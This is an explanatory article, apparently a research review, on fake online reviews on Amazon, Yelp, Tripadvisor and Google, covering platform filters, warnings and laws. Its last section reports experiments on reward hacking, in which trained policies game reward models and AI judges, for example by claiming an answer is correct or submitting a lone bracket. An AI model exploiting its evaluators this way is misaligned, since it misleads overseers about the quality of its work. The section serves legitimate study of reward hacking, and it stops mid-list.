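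The number of new reviews a week fell by about 21% in the later weeks, which explains only part of the 70% rise in the share of one-star reviews. Together, the two figures imply roughly a third more one-star reviews a week. Either the customers who came during the campaign were more disappointed than earlier ones, or there were more of them. Average ratings fell below their starting level, which suggests disappointment, unless earlier campaigns had inflated that level.

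He and colleagues also looked for disappointment in the text by training a simple classifier to tell one-star reviews written before a campaign from those written after it. It was 61% accurate, somewhat better than guessing. Words such as "broke", "stop work" and "waste money" were more typical of the later reviews, while the earlier ones had more words for particular products, such as "earplug" and "duvet". This fits the idea that buyers felt cheated, but a product that has been on sale longer has also had more time to break.

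### Earlier evidence from hotels and restaurants

Before anyone had watched sellers buy reviews on this scale, researchers had to infer fraud from indirect evidence. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of 2,931 American hotels on Expedia and Tripadvisor. Anyone could post a review on Tripadvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked a stay through the site in the previous six months. Planting reviews was therefore much cheaper on Tripadvisor.

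The sites' averages alone reveal little, because their users differ. Tripadvisor's were harsher, with an average rating of 3.52 stars compared with 3.95 on Expedia. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore calculated, for each hotel,

share of five-star reviews on Tripadvisor − share of five-star reviews on Expedia

and asked whether this gap was larger for hotels with more reason to cheat. They did the same for one- and two-star reviews, to look for attacks by competitors.

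They expected more cheating from small owners because a fake review helps only one hotel, but if Tripadvisor catches the owner, the penalty can spread to all of the owner's hotels. After an executive at an Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, for example, Tripadvisor put a public warning on that hotel and removed reviews of others in the same group.

The results fit this expectation. The gap in five-star reviews was about 5.5 percentage points larger for an independent hotel with a small owner than for a chain hotel with a large owner, or about seven extra positive reviews on a typical page with 120 reviews. A hotel within half a kilometre of an independent competitor with a small owner had about six more negative reviews than an isolated hotel.

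The evidence that hotels post fake negative reviews of their neighbors is stronger than the evidence that they post fake praise of themselves. Independent hotels might get more five-star reviews on Tripadvisor because its users like them more than Expedia's users do. Controlling for other hotel characteristics roughly halved the estimated effects on five-star reviews, which suggests that differences in taste matter. But it is hard to see why Tripadvisor's users in particular would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, which most guests don't know.

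On Amazon, this design would fail because recruited reviewers buy the product. Having to buy it also makes attacking a competitor more expensive than praising one's own product. To attack a competitor's $25 product, a seller would have to repay the reviewer about $27 and get none of it back from Amazon, while praising the seller's own would have a net cost of about $19. The attack would also help every other competitor. Therefore, He and colleagues expected few hostile reviews on Amazon, although Mayzlin and colleagues had found signs of many on Tripadvisor.

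Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, took a third approach and treated the reviews that Yelp's filter hid as a proxy for fakes. According to He and colleagues' summary, these reviews were more common for restaurants with low ratings, independent restaurants, and restaurants with more close competitors. This approach can cover restaurants whose owners never publicly advertise for reviewers, but it inherits the filter's mistakes. Yelp's software is more likely to hide reviews from less-established users, so a restaurant that attracts many first-time reviewers could look more fraudulent than it is.

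Restaurants suspected of faking reviews on Yelp had low ratings, while sellers who bought reviews on Amazon had high ones. Restaurants and cheap imports may attract different kinds of cheating. The Amazon sellers may also have had high ratings because their earlier fake reviews had stayed up, whereas Yelp's filter had kept the restaurants' fakes out of their ratings.

### Do good sellers use fake reviews as advertising?

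In Dellarocas's model, better firms can be the ones that plant more praise, in which case fake reviews help buyers find good products. Economists have similarly argued that a firm with a good product can afford to spend more on advertising, because the customers it attracts will come back or recommend the product to others. The seller of a new product without a reputation seems to have the strongest reason to buy reviews, since a few early ones could bring in customers who then leave honest praise.

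The Amazon evidence only partly fits this account. Review buyers started with higher ratings than their competitors, and they increased their ordinary advertising while buying reviews. But if their products were good, sales and ratings should have held up after the campaign ended, and neither did.

In a separate analysis, He and colleagues looked at new products, defined as those that had been on Amazon for no more than four months and had eight or fewer reviews. The sales rank of these products improved more at first, by about 40% compared with 21% for other products. Afterwards, their sales fell much as other products' did, and their ratings fell further. Among products less than 60 days old when recruiting began, more than 20% of new reviews had one star two months after recruiting stopped.

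*Misinformation and Mistrust* models demand on Amazon using shoppers' beliefs and observations of sellers who buy fake reviews. In its simulations, fake reviews shift sales from honest to dishonest sellers and leave consumers worse off.

The claim therefore looks wrong for most of the sellers in these groups. Some good sellers probably do buy reviews, perhaps because their competitors do, a temptation that Osborne also describes. Dellarocas's condition is about whether better firms inflate more than worse ones. Testing this directly would require a measure of quality that doesn't come from reviews, but the study by He and colleagues had only customers' ratings.

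### What shoppers lose

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomized experiment to measure the harm to shoppers, using a nationally representative sample of 10,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants picked a type of product, browsed a site that resembled Amazon, and chose one of five products. The researchers knew that one of the five was better than the others and one was worse. They gave participants an incentive to choose the product they really wanted.

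Fake reviews made people more likely to choose lower-quality products. Akesson and colleagues estimated the loss at about 12 cents for every dollar spent, or $3 on a $25 purchase. People who distrusted reviews lost less. People who often shopped online lost more, so experience apparently didn't teach them to correct for inflated ratings. Robert Metcalfe, one of the researchers, told Axios (*Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says*, 2022) that frequent Amazon users shop faster and tend to trust the site more.

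Random assignment makes this experiment the clearest evidence that fake reviews cause bad choices. But the experimenters chose which products the fake reviews would promote, whereas sellers make that choice on Amazon. So we can't apply the 12-cent figure to all online shopping without knowing how many products have fake reviews and how bad those products are.

A short educational intervention reduced the harm by 44%, but Osborne concluded that awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews. Both could be right, since shoppers can probably use advice given during an experiment more easily than advice from a campaign they saw months ago.

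Shoppers can also lose by trusting reviews too little and passing over good products. In the simulations from *Misinformation and Mistrust*, lower prices largely make up for this loss. When shoppers pay less attention to ratings, a high rating gives a seller less of an advantage, so sellers compete more on price. Most of the remaining harm comes from shoppers believing fake reviews and buying worse products.

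### How common are fake reviews?

Watching Facebook groups can show who buys reviews, but not what share of all reviews is fake. Overgoor and colleagues tried to estimate that share with their public-data method, which had found 92.2% of known recruited reviewers. They applied it to a collection of Amazon reviews from 2023 and found that about one in eight "Verified Purchase" five-star reviews, and nearly one in five of all five-star reviews, were inside networks that looked like coordinated recruitment.

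That doesn't mean that one in eight verified five-star reviews is fake, because the networks may also include honest reviews. If p is the true share of recruited reviews and f is the share of honest reviews that the method wrongly includes, then

0.922p + f(1 − p) = 0.125

assuming that it finds reviews as reliably as it finds reviewers. The answer depends heavily on f.

| Honest reviews wrongly included (f) | True share of recruited reviews (p) |
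|---|---|
| 0% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 3.0% |

The method was mostly right about the 100 bursts of reviews it ranked as most suspicious. But cases closer to the cutoff are bound to be less certain, and they may make up most of the one in eight.

Estimates also differ because they count different things. Overgoor and colleagues' figures cover five-star reviews, which sellers are most likely to buy, so the share among all reviews could be lower. Tripadvisor counts the fakes it catches among submitted reviews, including many it never publishes. Yelp doesn't recommend about 30% of its reviews, but some of those come from honest newcomers. Estimates also depend on the definition of a fake review. A count of reviews by people who never used the product would miss a recruited reviewer who tried the coffee maker before praising it in exchange for a refund.

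Mayzlin and colleagues' method measures only how much more some hotels cheat than others, and they say it can't estimate the total number of fake reviews. If every hotel had planted ten fake reviews on Tripadvisor, their comparison would have found no difference between owners.

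## What platform filters, penalties and laws have achieved

Nobody knows exactly how many fake reviews there are, so platforms report their progress by counting what they take down. According to Samantaray, Google Maps blocked or removed more than 292 million reviews in 2025 for breaking its policies and published over a billion. It also restricted more than 782,000 accounts and removed over 13 million fake business profiles. In Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience*, the company gives no exact figure and writes only that it blocked "hundreds of millions" of suspected fakes that year. Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, put the share of submissions that Yelp and Tripadvisor remove in a typical year at up to 9%. (Yelp hides many more without removing them.)

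These counts don't measure the same thing. Google's covers reviews that break any of its policies, whether or not they are fake. Amazon's covers suspected fakes that it blocked, and a crude program that submits the same text a thousand times could add a thousand to such a count, even if those reviews were unlikely to mislead shoppers. Some researchers remain concerned despite the large counts. Temple University's *Can online reviews be trusted?* (2026) describes a commentary in which Susan Mudambi and David Schuff, who have researched online reviews for years, argue that review systems are becoming more vulnerable to manipulation.

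### What a count of removals leaves out

Suppose that three sites each receive 1,000 reviews and remove 90 of them.

| Site | Fakes submitted | Fakes removed | Fakes published | Honest reviews removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate filter | 100 | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| Weak filter | 300 | 60 | 240 | 30 |
| Overzealous filter | 40 | 36 | 4 | 54 |

All three would report that they removed 9% of submissions. Each publishes 910 reviews. Fakes make up 1.6% of these on the site with the accurate filter, 26% on the site with the weak filter and 0.4% on the site with the overzealous filter. The site with the overzealous filter would look cleanest to a shopper, although most of the reviews it removed were honest. A rise in removals from one year to the next is just as ambiguous, because spammers may have submitted more fakes, the filter may have improved, or the platform may have started removing reviews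 on weaker suspicion.

Telling these cases apart requires reviews of known origin, such as those Tripadvisor's undercover investigators collect. Outsiders have bought reviews themselves, watched sellers buy them, or rechecked pages to see which reviews had disappeared.

### Deletions that come too late

Sherry He and colleagues found that, among the products they followed, Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews of those whose sellers had recruited reviewers on Facebook, compared with 23% for competing products. Amazon was therefore deleting a larger share of reviews from the right products. But the 43% covers honest and recruited reviews together, so it doesn't show what share of the recruited ones Amazon caught. The 23% is also high for products whose sellers hadn't been seen cheating. Some of those sellers may have bought reviews through other channels, or Amazon may have deleted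 many honest reviews.

Amazon took more than 100 days on average to delete a review, with a median of 53 days. The median recruiting campaign lasted six days, so the seller had typically stopped recruiting more than a month before Amazon deleted the review.

That delay makes cheating much more profitable. A recruited review for a $25 product that costs $15 to make pays for itself once it brings in 2.4 honest sales. If the review brings in sales only while it is visible, a seller whose review stays up for 53 days needs one extra sale every 22 days to break even. If Amazon deleted the review after five days, the seller would need one about every two days. Faster deletion could therefore deter sellers even if the filter caught no more fakes. The results of Amazon's March 2020 purge support this.

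Deleting a review also doesn't immediately undo its effect. Amazon sellers kept most of their gains in search position for two months after recruiting fake reviewers, and on Apple's App Store the distortion can take up to six months to clear, according to *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*.

### Buying reviews to test the filters

The British consumer organisation Which? tested three sites by inventing a company, Gold Lion Labs, and buying it five-star reviews. Walsh reported in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* that brokers charged as little as £4 a review. Which? used a broker called Xealme, which got 11 reviews onto Facebook in a day and 19 onto Google within a week. Trustpilot took longer, but after three weeks Gold Lion Labs had 19 five-star reviews there and a score of 4.6, a full point above its category average. Two of those reviews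 contained the same French text, which translates as "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!"

Walsh doesn't report how many reviews Xealme tried to post, so readers can't calculate from the test what share each filter missed. The test does show that the fakes left traces anyone could follow. The 19 Facebook profiles that praised Gold Lion Labs had also reviewed 168 other businesses in common, including a Mexican restaurant in Oregon. He et al. trained their detector on this kind of overlap between reviewers.

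Facebook was slow to act on the evidence it received. Which? gave it 29 suspicious profiles, and it removed 18. It removed the rest only after more than a month and further pressure, and most of the businesses those profiles had praised kept ratings of at least four stars. A better classifier would not have helped much, because Facebook already knew which profiles were suspicious. The investigation predates Britain's current law on fake reviews, so the three sites may do better today.

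### What honest reviewers lose

Yelp lets visitors see the reviews it doesn't recommend, so researchers can check whether it later reclassifies a review. In *Reviews in motion*, Amos, Maio and Mittal revisited in 2020 the pages of the Chicago hotels and restaurants that Mukherjee and colleagues had studied in 2012. They found 66,922 of the same reviews still on the site.

| Yelp's decision in 2012 | Recommended in 2020 | Not recommended in 2020 |
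|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 56,048 | 2,249 |
| Not recommended | 3,566 | 5,059 |

Yelp had changed its decision on 8.69% of the reviews. It had hidden only 3.9% of those it once recommended, but it now recommended 41.3% of those it once hid.

Mukherjee and colleagues had counted those hidden reviews as fake when they tested their classifiers. By Yelp's own later judgment, about four in ten of the labels that could still be checked were wrong. The share among all the original labels was probably lower, because reviews no longer on the site could not be checked, and these may have included the most blatant fakes.

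If the filter later recommends a review it had hidden, that doesn't prove the review is honest either. One review from October 2020 stayed hidden until its author had posted three more. The author could have been a newcomer whose review the filter wrongly hid, but a patient spammer could build up an account in the same way.

Yelp reclassified reviews less often over shorter periods. The researchers checked 5,773 Chicago businesses eight times in 11 months and found that Yelp had reclassified 0.87% of about 1.4 million reviews. It reclassified more than 1,200 of them at least twice, and a few as many as five times. When Yelp filters out a review and later restores it, at least one of those decisions must be wrong, whether or not the review is genuine.

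A wrong decision usually affects more than one review. In 1,175 cases, Yelp reclassified a review by someone who had written several, and in 924 of those cases the person's reviews ended up either all hidden or all visible. Yelp hid 18 reviews by one person for a time. If that person was honest, Yelp's visitors lost everything the person had written during that period, and the person may have stopped writing reviews.

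Reclassification can affect businesses just as much. One went from 3.5 to 4.5 stars after a reclassification, with no new reviews, and another fell from 2.5 to 1. The Fake Reviews Game showed that rechecking old reviews limits what an attacker can build up over time. On real sites, however, rechecking also makes ratings less stable.

The researchers also found that Yelp's filter recommended 87% of a typical business's reviews in the richest fifth of neighbourhoods, compared with 78% in the middle fifth. Richer areas may attract fewer fakes, or the filter may work better on the kind of reviewer who lives there. As with the less-established users whom Singhal and Pacheco studied, we can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

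### Raising the price and slowing the pace

Some defences, mainly purchase verification, make fake reviews more expensive to produce, which helps even if the filter can't recognise them. A recruited review of a $25 product on Amazon costs the seller about $19, roughly four times as much as the cheapest reviews Which? found for sites where the reviewer needn't buy anything. The comparison is rough, since the prices come from different years and kinds of business. Sellers on Amazon responded to verification by paying real customers to buy and review their products, so the "Verified Purchase" label now does little to separate honest reviews from recruited ones.

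Verification also excludes some honest customers. A guest who books directly with a hotel, for example, can't review it on Expedia.

Google announced in April 2026 that when its systems detect a spike in spam reviews, it removes the fakes, pauses new reviews on the page, alerts the owner and tells visitors about the pause. The main aim is to stop extortion with fake one-star reviews. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had reported that restaurants, contractors and other small businesses struggled to get such reviews taken off Google.

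A case from the Which? investigation shows how much a pause could help. A sole trader received 11 hostile reviews on Facebook over two dates, and his rating fell from five stars to below three. If those reviews all gave one star and the rating was a simple average, he had at most ten reviews beforehand. With ten five-star reviews, 11 one-star reviews bring the average down to 2.9. A pause after the first three would have left it at 4.1, even before anyone deleted those three.

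Pausing reviews does less against a seller who posts them slowly, since a broker who adds one every other day can avoid causing a spike. Xealme already posted more slowly on Trustpilot than on Facebook, though Walsh doesn't say whether it did so to avoid detection. Honest customers can't post during a pause either, and a competitor might trigger one deliberately to stop a new restaurant from collecting reviews in its opening week. Google has announced the feature but hasn't published how often it interrupts honest reviewers.

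Some spikes in reviews consist of sincere opinions. After a political or cultural controversy, crowds may "review bomb" a business, often without having been there. Rutgers University's *Not All “Review Bombing” Is Bad for Business* describes research by the geographer Will Payne, who found that tough moderation by sites such as Yelp can suppress reasonable opinions and context that customers use to decide where to spend their money.

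### Naming the offenders

Yelp has put public warnings on some businesses' pages since 2012. A "Suspicious Review Activity" alert means that Yelp has noticed, for example, many positive reviews from one IP address. A "Compensated Activity" alert means that Yelp caught someone offering payment for reviews, which is much more direct evidence of manipulation. The warning usually stays up for 90 days, and Yelp excludes the offending reviews from the business's average rating.

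Watson and colleagues collected 749,514 reviews of the 4,963 businesses that received alerts between 2012 and 2023. They compared these with businesses in a dataset that Yelp publishes for researchers, and estimated, in simplified form,

rating = business effect + month effect + γ × running average + difference in that quarter

The business and month effects serve the same purpose as the product and week effects in the Amazon study, and the running average adjusts for the influence of earlier ratings on new reviewers. The table shows how far, in stars, alerted businesses rose above their usual level in each quarter before or after the alert, after these adjustments.

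| Quarter | All alerts | Suspicious activity | Compensated activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 before | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.23 |
| 4 before | +0.18 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| 2 before | +0.32 | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| 1 before | +0.26 | +0.23 | +0.33 |
| Alert on display | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 4 after | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| 12 after | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.02 |

Ratings returned to their usual level as soon as the alert appeared, and across all the businesses they stayed statistically indistinguishable from that level for the next three years. The number of new reviews also fell. Watson and colleagues concluded that alerts seem to curb the effect of fake reviews.

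They probably do, but the banner may not be the only cause. Yelp removes the fake reviews from the average at the same time. Ratings on Amazon, which doesn't display such warnings, also fell after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. Yelp uses secret criteria to choose which businesses get the banner, and Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this selection could have produced the pattern. To isolate the banner's effect, Yelp would have to display it for a random half of the businesses it catches.

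The lack of a rebound is more persuasive, because a business that had only paused could have resumed buying after the 90 days. A few may have done so, since ratings for businesses with suspicious-activity alerts were again about 0.1 stars above normal nearly three years later. That difference is small enough to have other explanations, such as better service.

The alerts also came late. Ratings began to climb 15 quarters before the alerts, so some businesses may have been inflating them for almost four years. Other users marked reviews from that period as "useful" more than half a million times, though many of those reviews were presumably honest.

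An experiment by the same researchers gives better evidence of how a warning affects customers. They showed 303 people a Yelp page for a café, and a random half first saw an alert that someone had tried to cheat. On a seven-point scale, the alert lowered people's interest in the café from 4.84 to 4.26 but raised their opinion of Yelp's integrity from 4.48 to 5.17. INFORMS's *New Research Says Displaying Fake Reviews Increases Consumer Trust in Review Platforms* describes a survey in which 80% of users likewise said they would trust a platform more if it displayed the fraudulent reviews it had found.

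But the alert also made people less likely to read any of the café's reviews. The share who opened at least one fell from 78% to 65%, although the reviews were the same in both groups. Honest customers who review an alerted business therefore lose some readers. *Red Flag! The Consequences of Alerting Consumer to Fake Reviews* raises a related objection, that people who see a warning may overcorrect their opinion of the business and end up with a new bias.

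Watson and colleagues found that people who reviewed a business that carried an alert went on to write better reviews of other businesses, both on Yelp and in experiments. If this holds up, a platform that silently deletes fakes misses a chance to improve its honest reviews.

Research at George Mason University on Yelp's 90-day alerts also suggests that getting caught hurts a business. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reported that businesses with fake praise can damage their reputation and lose customers' trust. Yi Cao, one of the researchers, said that Yelp seems to rely substantially on reports from consumers and business owners. That makes the alerts less dependent on a classifier, but businesses that cheat have less to fear if nobody reports them.

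An alert doesn't correct the rating beside it. Which? found a business with a Trustpilot warning for misleading behaviour that still had a score of 4.9 from 974 reviews. People who had never reviewed anything else had left 91% of its five-star ratings. A competitor could also trigger an alert by buying fake reviews for a rival, which is the reason He and colleagues gave against banning sellers. Yelp can reduce that risk by catching the buyers directly, as it has done in at least one sting operation. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas found that the businesses it caught fitted the same pattern of incentives as those with many filtered reviews.

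### Brokers, regulators and courts

Legal action against brokers aims to cut the supply of fake reviews. Xealme claimed to have produced nearly 16,000 reviews for 570 customers, so stopping one broker could in principle protect hundreds of pages. After the Which? investigation, Trustpilot sent Xealme a cease-and-desist letter, and the broker withdrew its Trustpilot service. Walsh doesn't mention it withdrawing its Google or Facebook services. Amazon has won a series of cases against brokers, including the one in Milan against Realreviews.it. But customers can move to another broker. Which? found dozens of sellers of Google reviews by searching Google.

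In the United States, the FTC's rule on fake reviews has been in force since October 21, 2024. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to The National Law Review, far more than a single fake review can earn. If a $19 recruited review brings ten genuine sales at a profit of $8 each, the seller gains about $61. Even a one-in-870 chance of paying the maximum penalty would wipe out that expected gain.

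The actual chance of a penalty seems to have been low. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the FTC's first coordinated public action under the rule, in which it sent warning letters to ten companies on December 22, 2025. The letters were not findings that anyone had broken the rule, and the FTC didn't name the recipients, so the companies avoided even the bad publicity of a Yelp alert. Ten letters is very few compared with the thousands of daily requests in the Facebook groups that He and colleagues watched. Many of the sellers in those groups were in China, where a US agency would find it hard to collect a fine.

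Britain has put more of the responsibility on platforms, which are easier for regulators to reach. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them. The Act's consumer rules took effect in April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

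Google and Amazon gave the CMA formal undertakings that year. Google agreed to put warnings on the pages of British businesses that use fake reviews to boost their ratings, and to act against people who repeatedly post them. Amazon agreed to punish offending sellers, with bans if necessary. It also promised to tackle "catalogue abuse", in which a seller attaches the reviews of a successful product to a different one. Those reviews can all be genuine, so a filter that looks only for fake authors or fake purchases will miss the abuse. Either company could keep its promises without revealing how many fake reviews it misses.

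An older American law, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, stops businesses from using standard contracts to forbid honest criticism. INFORMS's *When Businesses Can’t Silence Reviews, Consumers Tell the Truth, New Study Finds* reports that Tripadvisor reviews of US hotels became longer and more negative after the law. The change was greatest for hotels with weak reputations or strong competition, which had the most to gain from preventing bad reviews.

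The FTC's newer rule also bans using threats to get negative reviews removed, as Sherwood News explained. Money can have the same effect. One London law firm in the Which? investigation offered an unhappy client £300 to take down a bad review. The hotel study found that people who had received legal threats wrote more positive reviews afterwards, and a filter for fakes cannot recover the criticism they decided not to post.

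## Training experiments in which a policy games a reward model or AI judge

Researchers who study AI training can choose the ground truth, whereas those who study Yelp or Amazon from outside seldom know which reviews are genuine. They treat a strong model or an answer key as the measure of true quality, train a policy against a weaker evaluator, and check whether true quality rises along with the evaluator's scores.

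### A large reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the design that most later experiments follow. Asking people to grade answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the results to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and recorded the gold score, which the optimization never used.

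One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers, the proxy scores them, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. The policy itself doesn't change, but the selected answers have a different distribution from its usual ones, with a KL divergence of

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of this divergence, the true reward followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

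where R is zero for the original policy. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. Both depend on the proxy. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
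| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Quality peaks when the proxy is used to choose from about 147 answers. The answer with the highest proxy score out of 24 million is no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, the curve was R = d(α − β log d), with different constants. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same quality, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods optimize.

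Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before quality fell. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off. It stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, which a developer could also achieve by ending the training sooner. (Kwa and colleagues later proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.)

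Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, where the proxy may, for example, keep rewarding longer answers well after the extra length has stopped helping. Light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality can't explain the decline, because quality would then keep rising.

Some newer methods train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimize, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them well. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

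### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The reasoning is that optimization resembles picking the best item from a random sample. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, so each further increase takes many more draws, and the developer needs comparisons to tell the draws apart. Raising the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, so in theory 500 times as much data yields about 40% more improvement.

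They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, while a straight line in M explained 57%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to distinguish the two from that result alone, but √(log M) was the better fit for the larger proxies.

A developer can use the minimum in the formula to decide how far to optimize. Once the KL divergence K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimization can only exploit the proxy's errors, so doubling M justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool rather than training a policy, and reinforcement learning uses KL divergence much less efficiently.

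### Whether the judge or its lead matters

Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of reward models, and the judge may be weaker than the policy it grades. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) asked whether how quickly and deeply a policy hacks its judge depends on the judge's own ability or on how far that ability exceeds the policy's.

The experiment used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and two small policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The judge received a problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution was correct was the reward. Wang trained 12 combinations of policy and judge for at least 150 steps, with two to four runs of each. The table shows five judges with the smaller policy.

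| Judge | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct, start → step 150 | Fooled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |

The fooled share is the rise in the judge's false-positive rate on training answers, divided by the largest possible rise. A value of 0 means the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than before training, and 1 means it accepts every wrong answer.

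None of the 12 combinations gained more than four percentage points of accuracy on new problems. To test whether the judge was the cause, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one still showed no clear gain, so the judge can't fully explain the smaller policy's results. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Wang also found no early phase in which the proxy helped. The policies mostly got better at producing the kinds of wrong answer that the judge already accepted.

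Many of those answers look like honest work. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the solution.

Judges with a higher initial AUC tended to have a lower fooled share (rank correlation −0.69). Within each model family, the larger judge did better, but size was a poor predictor across families, as the last three rows of the table show.

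The results on speed are weaker. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger lead over the 0.5-billion policy than the 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion policy. If the lead determined the pace, the first judge should have taken at least as long to reach a fooled share of one half, but it got there 3.5 times sooner. A second planned comparison had a result in the same direction, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about equally well, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policy.

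### Which loopholes a policy finds

A judge can have serious flaws that no policy ever exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their judges compared answers to math problems with the correct answer, but some would accept a lone bracket, or a statement that the answer was correct, in place of a solution. The researchers studied 14 such patterns.

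Reinforcement learning can strengthen a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the two rates to get what they called exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples in a training step:

exposure = answers per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Each training step used eight answers to each of 32 problems, or 256 in total. Suppose 2% of the answers claim special authority and the judge accepts 61% of those, while 0.5% offer an empty explanation and the judge accepts 90% of those. The first pattern then has an exposure of 3.1 accepted answers per step, and the second 1.2. Based on exposure, we would expect the policy to exploit the claim of authority first, even though the empty explanation would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

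The untrained policy almost never produced any of the 14 patterns (19 times in 174,760 answers). The researchers therefore taught it the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with each pattern. They then did 36 main training runs with seven judges.

A policy exploited the judge in 12 of those runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In only six of the 12 was that also the pattern the judge accepted most often, and in only two was it the pattern the policy produced most often. Six further runs each had two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions of which would be exploited first. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

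The runs without planting show that exploitation depends heavily on exploration. One judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems. Over 300 steps, an ordinary policy gave this judge 76,800 answers, but only five fitted any of the 14 patterns, and the policy never exploited the judge. In the main runs, a pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before its use rose sharply. At five matches per 300 steps, collecting 234 rewards would take about 14,000 steps, even if the judge accepted every match. The researchers built another judge to accept any answer that was not in the required box. The policy began exploiting that loophole by step 150, after about 300 accepted examples, presumably because it already left out the box sometimes.

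Exploitation also depended on difficulty, occurring only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, so a reward counts for more when the others fail. On hard problems, where judges accepted about a fifth of the answers, an accepted exploit pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy ones.

Exposure predicts which exploit the policy adopts first, but the policy may later switch to another. Even after one pattern fills most of the answers, a second pattern can overtake it if the judge accepts the second more often and the policy still produces it occasionally. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second had replaced the first by step 300.

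### Training a hacker to train an auditor

The flaws that matter depend on the policy, so one defence is to train a policy to find them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. In the first, a "hacker" policy plays against an "auditor" classifier while the reward model stays fixed. The two adapt to each other, as the two sides do in Nash-Detect, but the hacker can write any answer instead of choosing from a list of attacks.

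1. Reinforcement learning trains the hacker to get a high reward score without looking suspicious to the auditor. A KL penalty keeps its answers close to normal language.
2. The researchers pick out the hacker's most suspicious answers. These score well above the answer that people preferred, and they also differ from the rejected answer in an unusual way inside the reward model's network.
3. The auditor learns to tell these answers from the ones people preferred. It reads the reward model's internal activations, which contain more information than the final score.
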